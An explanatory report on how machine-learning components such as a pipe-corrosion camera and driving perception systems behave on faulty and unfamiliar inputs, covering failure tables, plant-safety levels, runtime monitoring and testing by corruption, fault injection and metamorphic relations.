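# How machine-learning components behave on faulty and unexpected inputs, and how to choose operating methods to suit

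## What the task is and the terms it uses

A learned component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Factories, road vehicles, aircraft, hospitals and office software now contain such components. All of them make mistakes, and all eventually receive inputs that nobody planned for. The people who build and run them therefore have to find out how they behave in these cases, and then use them in ways that limit the harm.

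At chemical plants, pipes corrode where they rest on their supporting beams, and the corrosion is hard to spot on a walk through a very large site. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC built a component that grades photographs of these contact points A (response required), B (follow-up required) or C (no problem). *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government collection from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes their system. Suppose an inspector photographs a badly rusted pipe in the rain. Water droplets on the lens blur and distort the image, a problem that *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) describes for traffic-sign cameras. The pipe appears as a brownish smear, and the component grades the photograph C.

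### Why the answer looks ordinary

An engineer could open the code of a conventional program for the same job and see whether it had a rule for unreadable photographs. A learned component has no comparable rule to check. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), its specification is its set of training examples, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their two answers. That assumption is reasonable for a pipe somewhat rustier than one training picture and somewhat cleaner than another, but it helps little when the photograph is a smear. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen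 and colleagues, 2021) attributes failures in traditional software to design errors, but describes learned systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm".

The missing rule explains why the answer may be wrong. The answer still looks normal because of the last step of a typical classifier, which computes one score for each grade from the pixels and uses a fixed formula to turn the scores into probabilities. If the scores for the three grades are a, b and c, the probability of grade C is e^c / (e^a + e^b + e^c). Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 give about 11% for A, 16% for B and 73% for C. The formula only compares the scores with one another, so the percentages add up to 100 whatever the picture contains, and even a smear gets a grade. Developers can add a fourth answer, "unreadable", but the component has to learn that from examples too, and those examples won't cover every case either.

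How often such answers are wrong depends on how bad the picture is. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an industrial component, similar to the pipe camera, that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. When its developers artificially degraded the test pictures, accuracy was 87.78% at the mild setting and below 40% at stronger ones, where blind guessing would score about 17%. Artificial damage is only a stand-in for real rain, but each wrong answer was the name of an ordinary defect, so the name alone would not have made a reader suspicious.

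Models that answer in sentences do the same thing. In the experiments of *MIRAGE* (2026), frontier models that had received no image confidently supplied number plates, expiry dates and lists of the people supposedly pictured. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images* (2025) tested four models on medical questions about pictures. When one question came with a blank placeholder instead of an electrocardiogram, several of the models confidently described findings from the placeholder.

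### The component and the system around it

The C on the smeared photograph is an error, which is an output of the component that is wrong for the input it was given. Whether the pipe goes on to leak depends on the system, which is the component together with the other software, equipment, people and procedures around it. The same Liaison Council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) distinguish the component from the system with nearly the same example. The component is the software that determines the degree of corrosion from pictures, and the system takes in drone photographs, grades them and displays the result. Myllyaho and colleagues define a failure as a departure from the service that the system should deliver. A failure happens only when an error spreads far enough to affect that service, so an error in the component need not cause one.

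Two uses of nearly the same component show how much the danger of an error depends on whether anyone checks the output. In the guidelines' use case, the component sorts pictures into those that call for a visual inspection and those that do not. An engineer checks the first group. For the second group, "not required" is the final decision, and neither a person nor any other mechanism checks it. A miss there is a silent failure, an error that nothing in the system detects when it happens. Mitsubishi Chemical's engineers kept up their inspection patrols alongside the camera, so someone still walks past a corroded pipe that the component has graded C. The component could make the same error at the same rate in both plants and be much more dangerous in the first. The Liaison Council's summary warns that its rating of how well people could avert the harm would change if no engineer confirmed the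 C grades.

### Strange inputs and wrong answers

An unexpected input is one that the developers did not plan for or did not represent in the training data, such as a picture taken through a wet lens. Faulty sensor readings count. Classifiers can get familiar inputs wrong and unexpected ones right, so a filter that rejects unusual inputs will miss some errors and discard some correct answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows both with a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The classifier got 127 of the 50,000 pictures wrong in the set it was trained on. On test pictures, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when the brightness was doubled, and to 37.9% at four times the normal brightness.

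Some kinds of unusual input reduce accuracy much more than others. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions about photographs with six kinds of damage. The better model was right 99% of the time on clean pictures and at least 87% of the time under five of the six kinds, including blur and glare. In severe low light it was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options. At least for these models, preparing for low light matters more than preparing for blur.

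Engineers use three terms to distinguish such matters. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the component should work. The European aviation regulator EASA includes "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions" in it, as quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). For the pipe camera, the ODD might be uninsulated pipes without snow on them, in daylight, through a clean dry lens. A photograph taken at midnight is outside this ODD, which can be checked with a clock alone.

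An out-of-distribution input is one that differs markedly from the training data. If the plant repaints its pipes in a green that no training picture contains, a photograph of a green pipe is out-of-distribution, even though it meets every condition in the ODD. The boundary is not always clear. Guérin and colleagues could find no principled brightness level at which a picture stops belonging with the training data, and they concluded that only the training pictures themselves certainly belong.

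An out-of-model-scope input is one on which this particular model fails, whether or not it resembles the training data. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer. A clear daylight photograph of rust that the component wrongly grades C is outside its scope. Replacing the component changes the scope, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Nobody can check during operation whether an input is in scope, because that requires the true answer, and anyone who had it would not need the component. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the term more narrowly, for inputs in which a model has not picked out enough task-relevant features. This report uses the broader meaning from here on.

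The three boundaries cross one another, as some invented photographs show:

| Photograph | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry lens, heavy rust | yes | yes | A, right |
| Daylight, dry lens, rust in the shadow of a beam | yes | yes | C, wrong |
| Newly green pipe, heavy rust | yes | no | A, right |
| Newly green pipe, lighter rust | yes | no | C, wrong |
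| Dusk, heavy rust, with similar dusk pictures in the training data | no | yes | A, right |
| Drops all over the lens, heavy rust | no | no | C, wrong |

Real training sets do contain images outside the ODD, like the dusk picture. In the runway photographs that Dario and colleagues used, only about 64% of the training images lay within the ODD.

The second row is the troublesome one. Guérin and colleagues measured how much trouble it causes by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every strange image and accepts every normal one. They could do this because they had assembled the strange images and knew which ones they were. Across 54 combinations of image collection and network, they counted the classifier's errors that the detector let through. The detector should do best when the strange images show new kinds of object, because the classifier is always wrong on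 those. Even then, it typically let through more than 7% of the errors, all of them on normal images. It let through more when the strange images were altered images.

### Four outcomes, and what accuracy leaves out

Once a system has some way of raising an alarm, every case has one of four outcomes. The alarm may come from a person who looks at the result or from a monitor, which is a mechanism that checks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation.

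- Right and used: the component grades a sound pipe C, and the plant acts on the grade.
- Right but flagged, or a false alarm: the grade is correct, but something marks the photograph as doubtful and an engineer spends time on it for nothing.
- Wrong and flagged: a rusted pipe gets a C, the alarm goes off, and somebody takes another photograph.
- Wrong and silent: a rusted pipe gets a C and nothing happens.

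A false alarm is a flag on a correct answer. A component that gives a sound pipe grade A has made an error, so if an engineer looks at the picture and overrules the grade, the outcome is wrong and flagged rather than a false alarm.

Dario and colleagues measure three of the outcomes as shares of all cases. Their safety gain is the share that is wrong and flagged, their residual hazard the share that is wrong and silent, and their availability cost the share that is right but flagged. Whatever remains is right and used. Accuracy, the figure that developers usually quote, is the share of right answers, flagged or not. It therefore fixes the sum of the two right outcomes and the sum of the two wrong ones, and leaves open how each sum divides. Take two plants whose components are both 95% accurate, with invented figures for every 1,000 photographs:

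| Outcome | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Right and used | 890 | 940 |
| Right but flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong and flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong and silent | 5 | 45 |

The second plant has nine times as many silent errors as the first, but the first has 50 more needless checks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost of a leak and of an engineer's hour, and accuracy reflects neither.

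An average also doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. A model may be right 99% of the time, as Myllyaho and colleagues observe, but the inputs it gets wrong are often the rare ones. Training usually minimises the average error, and the National Academies warn that this tends to improve results on common cases while worsening them on uncommon ones. This becomes a problem when the mix of cases changes, as it does when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. A change in the weather can cause the same problem for the pipe camera. Suppose it is right on 99% of dry photographs and 40% of wet ones. If 2% of photographs are wet, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 98%. In a rainy week with 30% wet, accuracy falls to about 81%, although the component has not changed. A test set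 with no wet photographs would not have revealed this drop. Valentin and colleagues make the general point that results on a finite test set may reveal little about inputs the set does not cover.

The direction of an error also matters, because missing corrosion can lead to deaths, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection. The Liaison Council's guidelines therefore split a component's quality into two parts, which a single accuracy figure mixes together. "Risk avoidance" concerns dangerous misjudgements, and "performance" concerns productivity, where a good long-run average is enough and individual mistakes are acceptable.

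### The task in two halves

Developers first have to find out which inputs make the component fail, how often it fails, in which direction its output is wrong, and whether anything detects the failure. They then choose an operating method that makes those failures tolerable. An operating method is the standing arrangement for using the component's output, including what happens when the component fails.

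The choice of operating method depends on what the tests find. Suppose they show that the component nearly always classifies photographs taken through a wet lens as A. The engineer who checks every A will catch these errors, and the plant will lose some time on rainy days. If the component classifies them as C instead, the engineer will never see them, and the plant will need a check for droplets before the component runs, a rule against taking photographs in the rain, or patrols. Testing is better than giving every component the heaviest protection, because each additional check causes false alarms, and a component is not worth having if people mostly set aside its answers.

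An operating method can include a fallback, which is what the system does instead when it should not use the component's output. For the pipe camera, the fallback could be taking a second photograph. Some fallbacks lead to a safe state, a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the minimal risk condition, and the usual example is a car parked clear of traffic. An operating method can also include referral, which passes a case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the component decides without referral, so if 105 photographs in 1,000 go to an engineer, coverage is 89.5%. Automated vehicles have their own form of referral, called remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries from the vehicle without steering it.

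Safety guidance in several industries calls for this kind of work. Under the Liaison Council's guidelines, plant owners set a component's requirements according to the harm a misjudgement could do and the safeguards outside the component. EASA's guidance, as Valentin and colleagues summarise it, calls for monitoring a component's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. For safety-critical applications in general, the National Academies call for systems that detect novelty and hedge against uncertainty, such as a car that slows down as it approaches an object its cameras cannot yet identify.

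## Listing the ways the component can fail and the harm each can do

Engineers will test the pipe camera with a wet lens only if someone has thought of that problem. To find such problems, they make a table with one row for each way the component can fail.

The first column gives the kind of input and the second what the component does with it, which is a guess until developers test it. The next two give who or what comes to harm, and how soon. The timing limits which responses can still help. The Liaison Council describes plant components that warn of trouble between 20 minutes and a few days ahead, and others that forecast the wear of machine parts weeks or months ahead. A weekly review could catch a mistaken wear forecast in time, but would usually come too late for a missed warning. The fifth column identifies silent failures by recording whether anyone would notice. The last states what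 behaviour would be acceptable, and developers should fill it in before testing so that the results don't lead them to lower the standard.

An invented table for the pipe camera might begin like this:

| Kind of input | What the component does | Who or what is harmed | How soon | Would anyone notice? | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame from a dead camera | Grades it C | Workers near a leak | Months | No | Give no grade, report the fault |
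| Camera repeats its last picture | Repeats its last grade | Workers near a leak | Months | Only by comparing pictures | Reject identical pictures |
| Glare turns the rust white | Grades it C | Workers near a leak | Months | No | Ask for a new picture |
| Snow on the pipe (outside the ODD) | Grades it C | Workers near a leak | Months | No | Give no grade |
| New green paint, sound pipe | Grades it A | Engineers' time | Same day | Yes, an engineer checks every A | Up to 50 needless checks a month |
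| Rust in the shadow of a beam | Grades it C | Workers near a leak | Months | Perhaps, on a patrol | Very few misses, with patrols continuing |
| Picture retouched by a contractor | Grades it C | Workers near a leak | Months | No | Accept pictures only from the plant's own cameras |
| Right picture, wrong pipe number | Grades the picture correctly | Workers near the other pipe | Months | When a crew finds a sound pipe | Reject pictures without a matching tag |

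### Where the rows come from

Sensor faults are the easiest failures to list, because sensors fail in a few familiar ways. One of the council's examples is a component that estimates the remaining thickness of a pipe's wall from the pipe's contents, flow and pressure. If the flow meter loses power, the software between the meter and the component may replace the missing reading with a zero, which looks the same as a pipe with no flow. A frozen meter repeats its last value, and each reading is plausible by itself. A saturated meter has reached the top of its range, so it reports 100 when the true flow is 140, and the component may underestimate the wear when it is fastest.

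To cover conditions outside the ODD, developers can take each stated limit in turn and list ways it could be broken, such as snow, darkness or insulation around the pipe. Each limit needs a second row for the case in which the check on it fails. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the car needs its cameras to detect fog, and if a learned component interprets the images, it will sometimes be wrong too.

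Unfamiliar content also turns up inside the ODD, as when new kinds of vehicle appear on ordinary roads or a plant buys new clamps. Developers can't foresee all of it, but they can be systematic about what they do know. *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), the fourth edition of a cross-industry quality guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), recommends writing down the attributes of a situation and then combining their values. For a component that forecasts a shop's sales, five kinds of day, five of weather, seven times of day, four seasons and the presence or absence of a local event make 1,400 combinations. Collecting data for every combination soon becomes impractical, so AIST asks for broad coverage at a coarse level and close attention to the dangerous combinations. Listing combinations also helps developers separate rare situations from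 those that never happen. A traffic-light recogniser in Tokyo has to cope with snow in spring, which may be absent from the collected data, but can ignore snow in summer.

Ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong are harder to anticipate because they don't look odd to a person, but the causes of these errors suggest where to look. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Similarly, if pipe inspectors took close-ups mainly of rust they had already spotted, the component may have learned to associate close-ups with rust, so rust seen from a distance should have its own row. Labeling mistakes are another cause, such as when an annotator fails to mark an object in a training picture.

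An attacker can also craft inputs to cause an error. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. In 2025 the National Academies reported that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to altered images, was not much above 70%. AIST's procedure is to list what needs protection, who might attack it and through which openings. It covers tampering with the training data as well as with the inputs. Few people would have a reason to attack a pipe camera, but a contractor might want to hide a bad repair.

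In the last row of the table, the drone's software attached the wrong pipe number to a picture, and the component then graded the picture correctly. A search for failures in the component alone would miss this one. The component's own mistakes can also cause errors in other systems, for example when a maintenance planner takes a wrong grade as its input and puts off a repair.

### Searching forward from failures and backward from harms

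Engineers have two established ways of finding failures to list. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work forward from each part of the system, listing the ways it can fail and tracing each failure to its effect on the whole. They also note each failure's causes and whatever would reveal it. In the traditional version, they score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Grading a corroded pipe C might score 9 × 4 × 9 = 324, and grading a sound pipe A might score 2 × 6 × 1 = 12. It is safer to look at severity first, because a rare failure that kills (9 × 2 × 2) gets the same product, 36, as a frequent nuisance (2 × 9 × 2).

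A learned component fits this method awkwardly because the causes of its failures are hard to identify. The failure modes themselves are few, since the pipe camera can only give a grade that is too low or too high, give it late, or give none. Engineers know from experience why a valve sticks, but the causes of a wrong C include nearly every row in the table above and others that nobody has thought of. The University of York's *Identifying machine learning deviations* makes finding such causes an explicit goal, and notes that this is harder than in traditional systems because learned components are hard to explain. The entry's practical guidance section says only "To be determined".

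Hazard analysis works backward from the harm. Suppose flammable liquid leaks from a pipe onto a walkway. The pipe's wall must have worn thin and gone unrepaired. Perhaps nobody repaired it because the component graded the pipe C and no patrol saw the rust, or because the drone never photographed the pipe. An FMEA of the component would not have identified the missing photograph as a cause, because none of the component's outputs was wrong. Engineers often draw this reasoning as a fault tree, which shows at each branch whether one cause is enough or several must occur together.

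For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) applies backward reasoning to accidents in which nothing has broken. Engineers start from a hazardous behaviour, such as a failure to brake, and ask which conditions could bring it about. The standard defines a triggering condition as a feature of a driving scene that sets off a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera and its software may both work as built, but the software may separate white from bright sky poorly. This weakness does no harm until the triggering condition occurs, when a white lorry appears against a bright sky.

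The same distinction applies to the pipes, where the wet lens is the triggering condition and the shortage of wet pictures in the training data is the weakness. Recording both is useful because the plant can remove either one, by training on wet pictures or by keeping the lens dry. The standard also allows for some hazardous scenes being unknown at the start, and the search is meant to reduce their number. For the same reason, AIST wants developers to combine the analysis of risks and failure modes with a look at data from an early trial, which may contain situations that nobody imagined during the analysis.

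### How the plant-safety guidelines set the demand

A finished table may have a hundred rows, some of which deserve more effort than others. The Liaison Council's guidelines (second edition, March 2021) give a detailed method for deciding how much to require of a component. The council took the structure from the first edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, published in June 2020, and adapted it to industrial plants.

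The structure has three layers. Quality in use is what the whole system must do for the people who rely on it, such as not overlooking a pipe that needs a visual inspection. External quality is what the component must deliver to make that possible, here a low rate of "not required" verdicts on pipes that need inspection. Internal quality covers what developers control directly. Its eight properties include how well the data cover the relevant situations, how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training examples, and whether quality lasts once the system is running.

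The upper two layers both separate risk avoidance from performance. For the component that estimates wall thickness, a limit on overestimates belongs to risk avoidance, because they delay a repair until the pipe leaks. Underestimates waste an inspection, so a limit on them belongs to performance.

The AI Performance Level (AIPL) is 2 when meeting a performance figure is mandatory, 1 when the developers need only do their best, and 0 when the project is still working out which figure to use. The council also assigns AIPL 2 when best effort is enough but the target is very high. The AI Safety Level (AISL), which covers risk avoidance, can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The decimals are there because the council fitted these levels below an older scale, the safety integrity levels (SIL) of the standard IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4 according to how dependably a safety function must work. Ordinary engineering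 makes no distinctions below SIL 1, but the council wanted some control of learned components even there.

Where the plant does not need a full SIL assessment from the outset, its owner reads the safety level from a table, shortened here:

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms it first | Output only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
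| Injury needing medical care, or damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller damage | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scratches that the victims could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "full assessment" is a SIL assessment of all the safety-related systems together, to decide how much of the safety requirement the learned component must meet. If its share is SIL 1, it gets AISL 1. If it needs no SIL, it gets at most AISL 0.2. If its share is SIL 2 or higher, the owner has to redesign the system, because the council forbids giving a learned component that level.

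The picture-screening component belongs in the first column, because nobody rechecks a pipe it has marked "not required". The owner needs the full assessment or a different design, unless a leak could at most scratch people who could easily get out of the way. The wall-thickness component belongs in the last column, because engineers weigh its estimate alongside other sensor data before deciding whether to measure the pipe.

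Greater human involvement moves a use to the right across the table, and independent safety equipment moves it down by reducing the harm a wrong output can do. An interlock, for example, shuts equipment down regardless of the learned component's output. In the council's example of a component that forecasts wear in plant equipment, a separate system already detects imminent failure, so the council sets no risk-avoidance requirement for the forecast. A third kind of protection monitors the component's output and limits or overrides it, for instance by keeping a proposed operating setting within a fixed range. If this protection runs constantly and its design is based on a SIL assessment, it lowers the level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, except where the table requires a full assessment.

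In the top row, where a mistake could kill, the full assessment is required in every column. Adding an engineer to confirm the output therefore doesn't remove the requirement, but an interlock of proven reliability might, by moving the use to a lower row. This preference for interlocks is sensible because the guidelines don't cover the procedures and manuals that people work by, and so provide no way to distinguish a careful check from a careless one. They also leave out hardware reliability, other software and cyber security. A plant that relied on them alone would have little guidance on several rows of its failure table, including the dead camera and the wrong pipe number.

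These levels determine the internal quality the component needs. AISL 0.1 or AIPL 1 requires level 1, AISL 0.2 or AIPL 2 requires level 2, and AISL 1 requires level 3. If the two differ, the higher requirement applies, so a component with AISL 0.2 and AIPL 1 has to meet level 2 for everything except the balance of the data, which has separate requirements for safety and performance. Even at level 1, developers must identify the important differences in the environment and prepare cases for the combinations that carry serious risk. For pipe pictures, the council names sunlight, weather, season and time of day as important differences.

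AIST has since widened its general guideline. The first edition had three external qualities: risk avoidance, performance and fairness. The council dropped fairness because its components judge equipment, not citizens. AIST's third edition, in 2022, added privacy and AI security, which brings crafted inputs into the scheme. Security has no levels of its own and is based on a separate risk assessment. The fourth edition increased the internal properties to 14, adding, among others, an analysis of the problem before any work on data, and continuous monitoring and record-keeping in operation. AIST's safety scale also goes higher than the council's, up to AISL 4, but AIST sets no criteria for levels 3 and 4 and instead tells developers to reconsider the design of the whole system.

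### Putting numbers on the rows

The council's table leaves out how often each mistake occurs. It treats every harmful mistake as likely, which is cautious and keeps the method simple, but two rows with the same harm can differ greatly in frequency. To see why this matters, suppose a plant photographs 10,000 contact points a month, and a miss means the component grades a corroded pipe C.

| | Ordinary pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | All |
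|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs a month | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Showing corrosion | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Share of corroded pipes missed | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Misses | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Corrosion is equally common in both groups, at 2%. Unfamiliar pictures make up a tenth of the total but account for 10 of the 19 misses, so an unfamiliar picture is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to result in a missed pipe. Even if the plant handled every unfamiliar picture perfectly, it would still miss nine corroded pipes a month in ordinary pictures.

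For a component with SIL 1, the council suggests using a range from IEC 61508, a failure probability of 1% to 10% each time the function has to act. The comparison is rough, because that range is meant for functions that have to act about once a year at most, and this component faces 200 corroded pipes a month. The component's overall figure of 9.5% is just under the 10% limit, but its 50% on unfamiliar pictures is far above it. If a repainting programme doubled the number of unfamiliar pictures while the total stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to 14%, which is over the limit.

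## Testing the component on faulty and unfamiliar inputs

The second column of the failure table, which lists what the component does with each kind of input, still contains guesses. Developers replace these with test results by producing each kind of input on purpose and recording what the component does.

### Damaging good pictures step by step

The easiest way to test a component on glare, rain or blur is to take pictures whose right answers the developers already know and add the damage by computer. The method goes back to ImageNet-C (2019), a public test set with 15 kinds of damage. Developers run the component on the clean pictures for comparison, then increase the damage one level at a time without retraining the component. Each damaged picture has a clean original, so if the component's answer changes, the damage must be the cause.

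Testing a component at increasing levels of damage to its inputs shows where its performance drops. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tests a crop-disease classifier on photographs of leaves, damaging the photographs in five ways at five levels each. Brightening them cut accuracy from 99.57% on clean photographs to 90.21% at the first level and 23.85% at the fifth. At the fifth level, darkening did about as much harm, while blur and compression did less. A plant's operators can use results like these to set a limit in the ODD, such as the brightest light in which inspectors may take photographs.

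A corruption test covers only the kinds of damage that somebody has written a formula for, and it usually applies them one at a time. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the usual collections group types of damage by benchmark design rather than by how a camera forms an image. A picture taken through a wet lens at dusk is blurred, dark and marked by reflections at once. A component may pass separate tests of blur and darkness and still fail on such a picture.

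### Recording the manner of failure

An error rate alone won't tell the plant what to do about glare. The developers also need to know whether the component's confidence falls, whether its output sticks, flickers or jumps, which way the errors go, and whether the right answers return when the input improves. Suppose they take clear photographs of 300 different corroded pipes and turn a growing share of the rust white. With invented figures, the completed row of the failure table might look like this:

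| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Kind of input | Glare turns the rust white |
| Guess before the test | Grades it C |
| Corroded pipes graded C | 15 without glare (5%), 24 in mild glare (8%), 96 in medium (32%), 231 in strong (77%) |
| Average probability behind those C grades | 58%, 61%, 74%, 88% |
| Direction | Grades became milder, never more severe |
| Steadiness | Shifting the white patch slightly changed the grade of 40 pipes in medium glare and 6 in strong |
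| Recovery | Immediate: the next clear picture gets its usual grade |
| Acceptable behaviour | Ask for a new picture. This never happened, so the component fails the row |

The test confirmed the guess, but it also showed that the component's confidence rises as the glare gets worse, so a rule that sends low-confidence grades to an engineer would miss many of the worst cases. Comparing the grades from several pictures would help in medium glare but not in strong glare, where the component gives the same wrong grade each time. The component recovers as soon as the glare is gone, so a photograph taken later in the day would probably solve the problem, if something prompts the inspector to take it.

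*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how different faults in a self-driving car's information about other vehicles affect its risk of collision. The researchers simulated 18,356 attempts by a car to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. In 8,695 of the runs, the car's control software received only ordinary, slightly inaccurate information about those vehicles, and roughly 1% of these runs ended in a collision. In the rest, the researchers altered the information further. Hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and inventing one multiplied them by 2.2. Delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Faults that lasted the whole run were worse than intermittent ones.

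Rotating the reported positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but no rotation to the left raised them detectably. The researchers attributed this to the layout of the junction, where all the traffic came from the left. Errors in the reported distances did not detectably increase collisions, but they cut the average closest approach from 8.6 to 7.1 metres, a problem that counting collisions alone would have missed.

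These multipliers come from one junction and a simple control program, and they would differ on another road. The researchers also made up the errors instead of taking them from a learned component. Even so, errors of the same size ranged from harmless to very dangerous, so developers have to work out which direction of error is harmful in each use.

### Injecting faults into sensors and computers

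In fault injection, engineers corrupt a system's data or hardware on purpose while it runs. To test the component that estimates pipe-wall thickness, they could record a normal day's readings and overwrite one hour of the flow meter's data, with zeros in one run, a frozen value in a second and the meter's maximum in a third. Comparing the estimates before, during and after that hour shows whether and how far they drift, and how long the component takes to recover. Recovery may be slow if the component bases each estimate on several hours of readings.

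*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software that adds faults to recordings from a vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Its 94 routines cover broken or worn hardware, weather and dirt, misalignment, errors in the sensor's own software, and combinations of these. Each fault has four levels of severity and can last for a chosen run of frames. The software labels every frame it alters, so testers can match each odd output to the fault that caused it. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig for testing driving software on physical computing hardware. Testers can use it to delay sensor data until frames drop out, misstate where a sensor points, and flip single bits inside the processors.

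Choosing where and when to inject a fault is difficult. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that random bit flips in a driver-assistance network brought the car dangerously close to the one ahead in 0.5% of simulated drives. When a search chose which bits to flip and when, the figure rose to 42%. Random injection helps estimate how often chance faults do harm, while a search shows how much harm a fault can do. The 42% therefore doesn't estimate how often drivers would encounter such a fault.

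### Changing an input in a known way

All these tests need a reference for the correct output, and for unfamiliar situations there may be none. Metamorphic testing works without one. Testers change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then compare the component's outputs for the original and changed inputs. Mirroring a photograph of a pipe should not change the pipe's grade. Adding rust to the photograph may make the grade more severe but must not make it milder. If the component gives the original an A and the mirror image a C, at least one of the grades is wrong, and the testers have found an error without grading the pipe themselves.

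In the notation used for model scope, f(x) is the component's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. If a change T does not affect the true answer, then Ω(T(x)) = Ω(x), so when f(T(x)) differs from f(x), at least one of the component's two answers is wrong. Matching answers do not show that the component is right, since a component that grades every picture C passes every test that compares a picture with its mirror image.

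*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that metamorphic testing has exposed inconsistent behaviour in driving networks under altered light and weather, and collisions in simulated drones. It also reports that writing enough metamorphic relations to cover real surroundings is difficult, because conditions vary and other road users are unpredictable.

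Making the altered pictures is another weak point. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses an image generator at a low strength setting to alter driving scenes. *AutoMT* (2025) draws its relations from traffic rules and edits real road images to match, but fewer than half of the edited images passed validation, even when people had written the relations. If an image editor smooths away the rust while adding rain to a pipe photograph, C becomes the right grade and the test reports a false error. Someone has to check the edited pictures before counting failures.

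### Other sites, simulated scenes and past incidents

Edited pictures still come from a familiar plant. To learn how the component will do elsewhere, developers hold out all the data from one site, season or camera model, train on the rest, and test on the held-out data. With five plants they can do this five times, holding out a different plant each time. If they split the photographs at random, pictures of the same pipe would end up in both the training and the test data, and the component could score well by recognising the pipe.

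The worst of the five results deserves as much attention as the average. If the component misses about 5% of corroded pipes at four plants and 30% at the fifth, a sixth plant could easily resemble the fifth. Developers should also test on held-out devices, as they do with sites. The National Academies describe a grasping robot whose success rate dropped drastically when the shape of its gripper changed. Held-out data can reveal only differences among the sites and devices the developers already have.

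Some scenes are too rare or dangerous to photograph, so developers build them in a simulator. Before relying on the simulator, they usually recreate some real scenes in it and check that the component gives similar outputs for both versions. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check is too weak. For each real street picture and its simulated version, the researchers looked for a small change to the pixels that would shift a driving model's output by a set amount. A map of the changed pixels roughly shows which parts of the scene the output depended on, and the researchers compared the maps for the two pictures.

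The comparison covered ten image generators and three driving models, on a narrow set of matched scenes. Similar outputs were at best a weak and inconsistent sign of similar maps. A lane finder could therefore draw the same lines in both pictures while relying on the road markings in one and on the background in the other. Simulating worn road markings would then give a misleading result.

Replaying past incidents tests the component on failures that really happened. When a patrol finds a corroded pipe that the component graded C, the plant runs the original photograph through each new version, along with variations in light and angle so that a new version can't pass by getting that one picture right. This is simple for a camera that only grades pictures. But if a new version brakes a car earlier than in the original accident, the recorded pictures no longer match the car's position, so developers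 have to rebuild the incident in a simulator.

Replay covers only the failures that people noticed and recorded, so it misses silent ones. Even a good record doesn't give failure rates. For example, Nascimento and colleagues used American crash reports to support their choice of a junction as the test scene, but the reports don't account for how much the vehicles drove at junctions.

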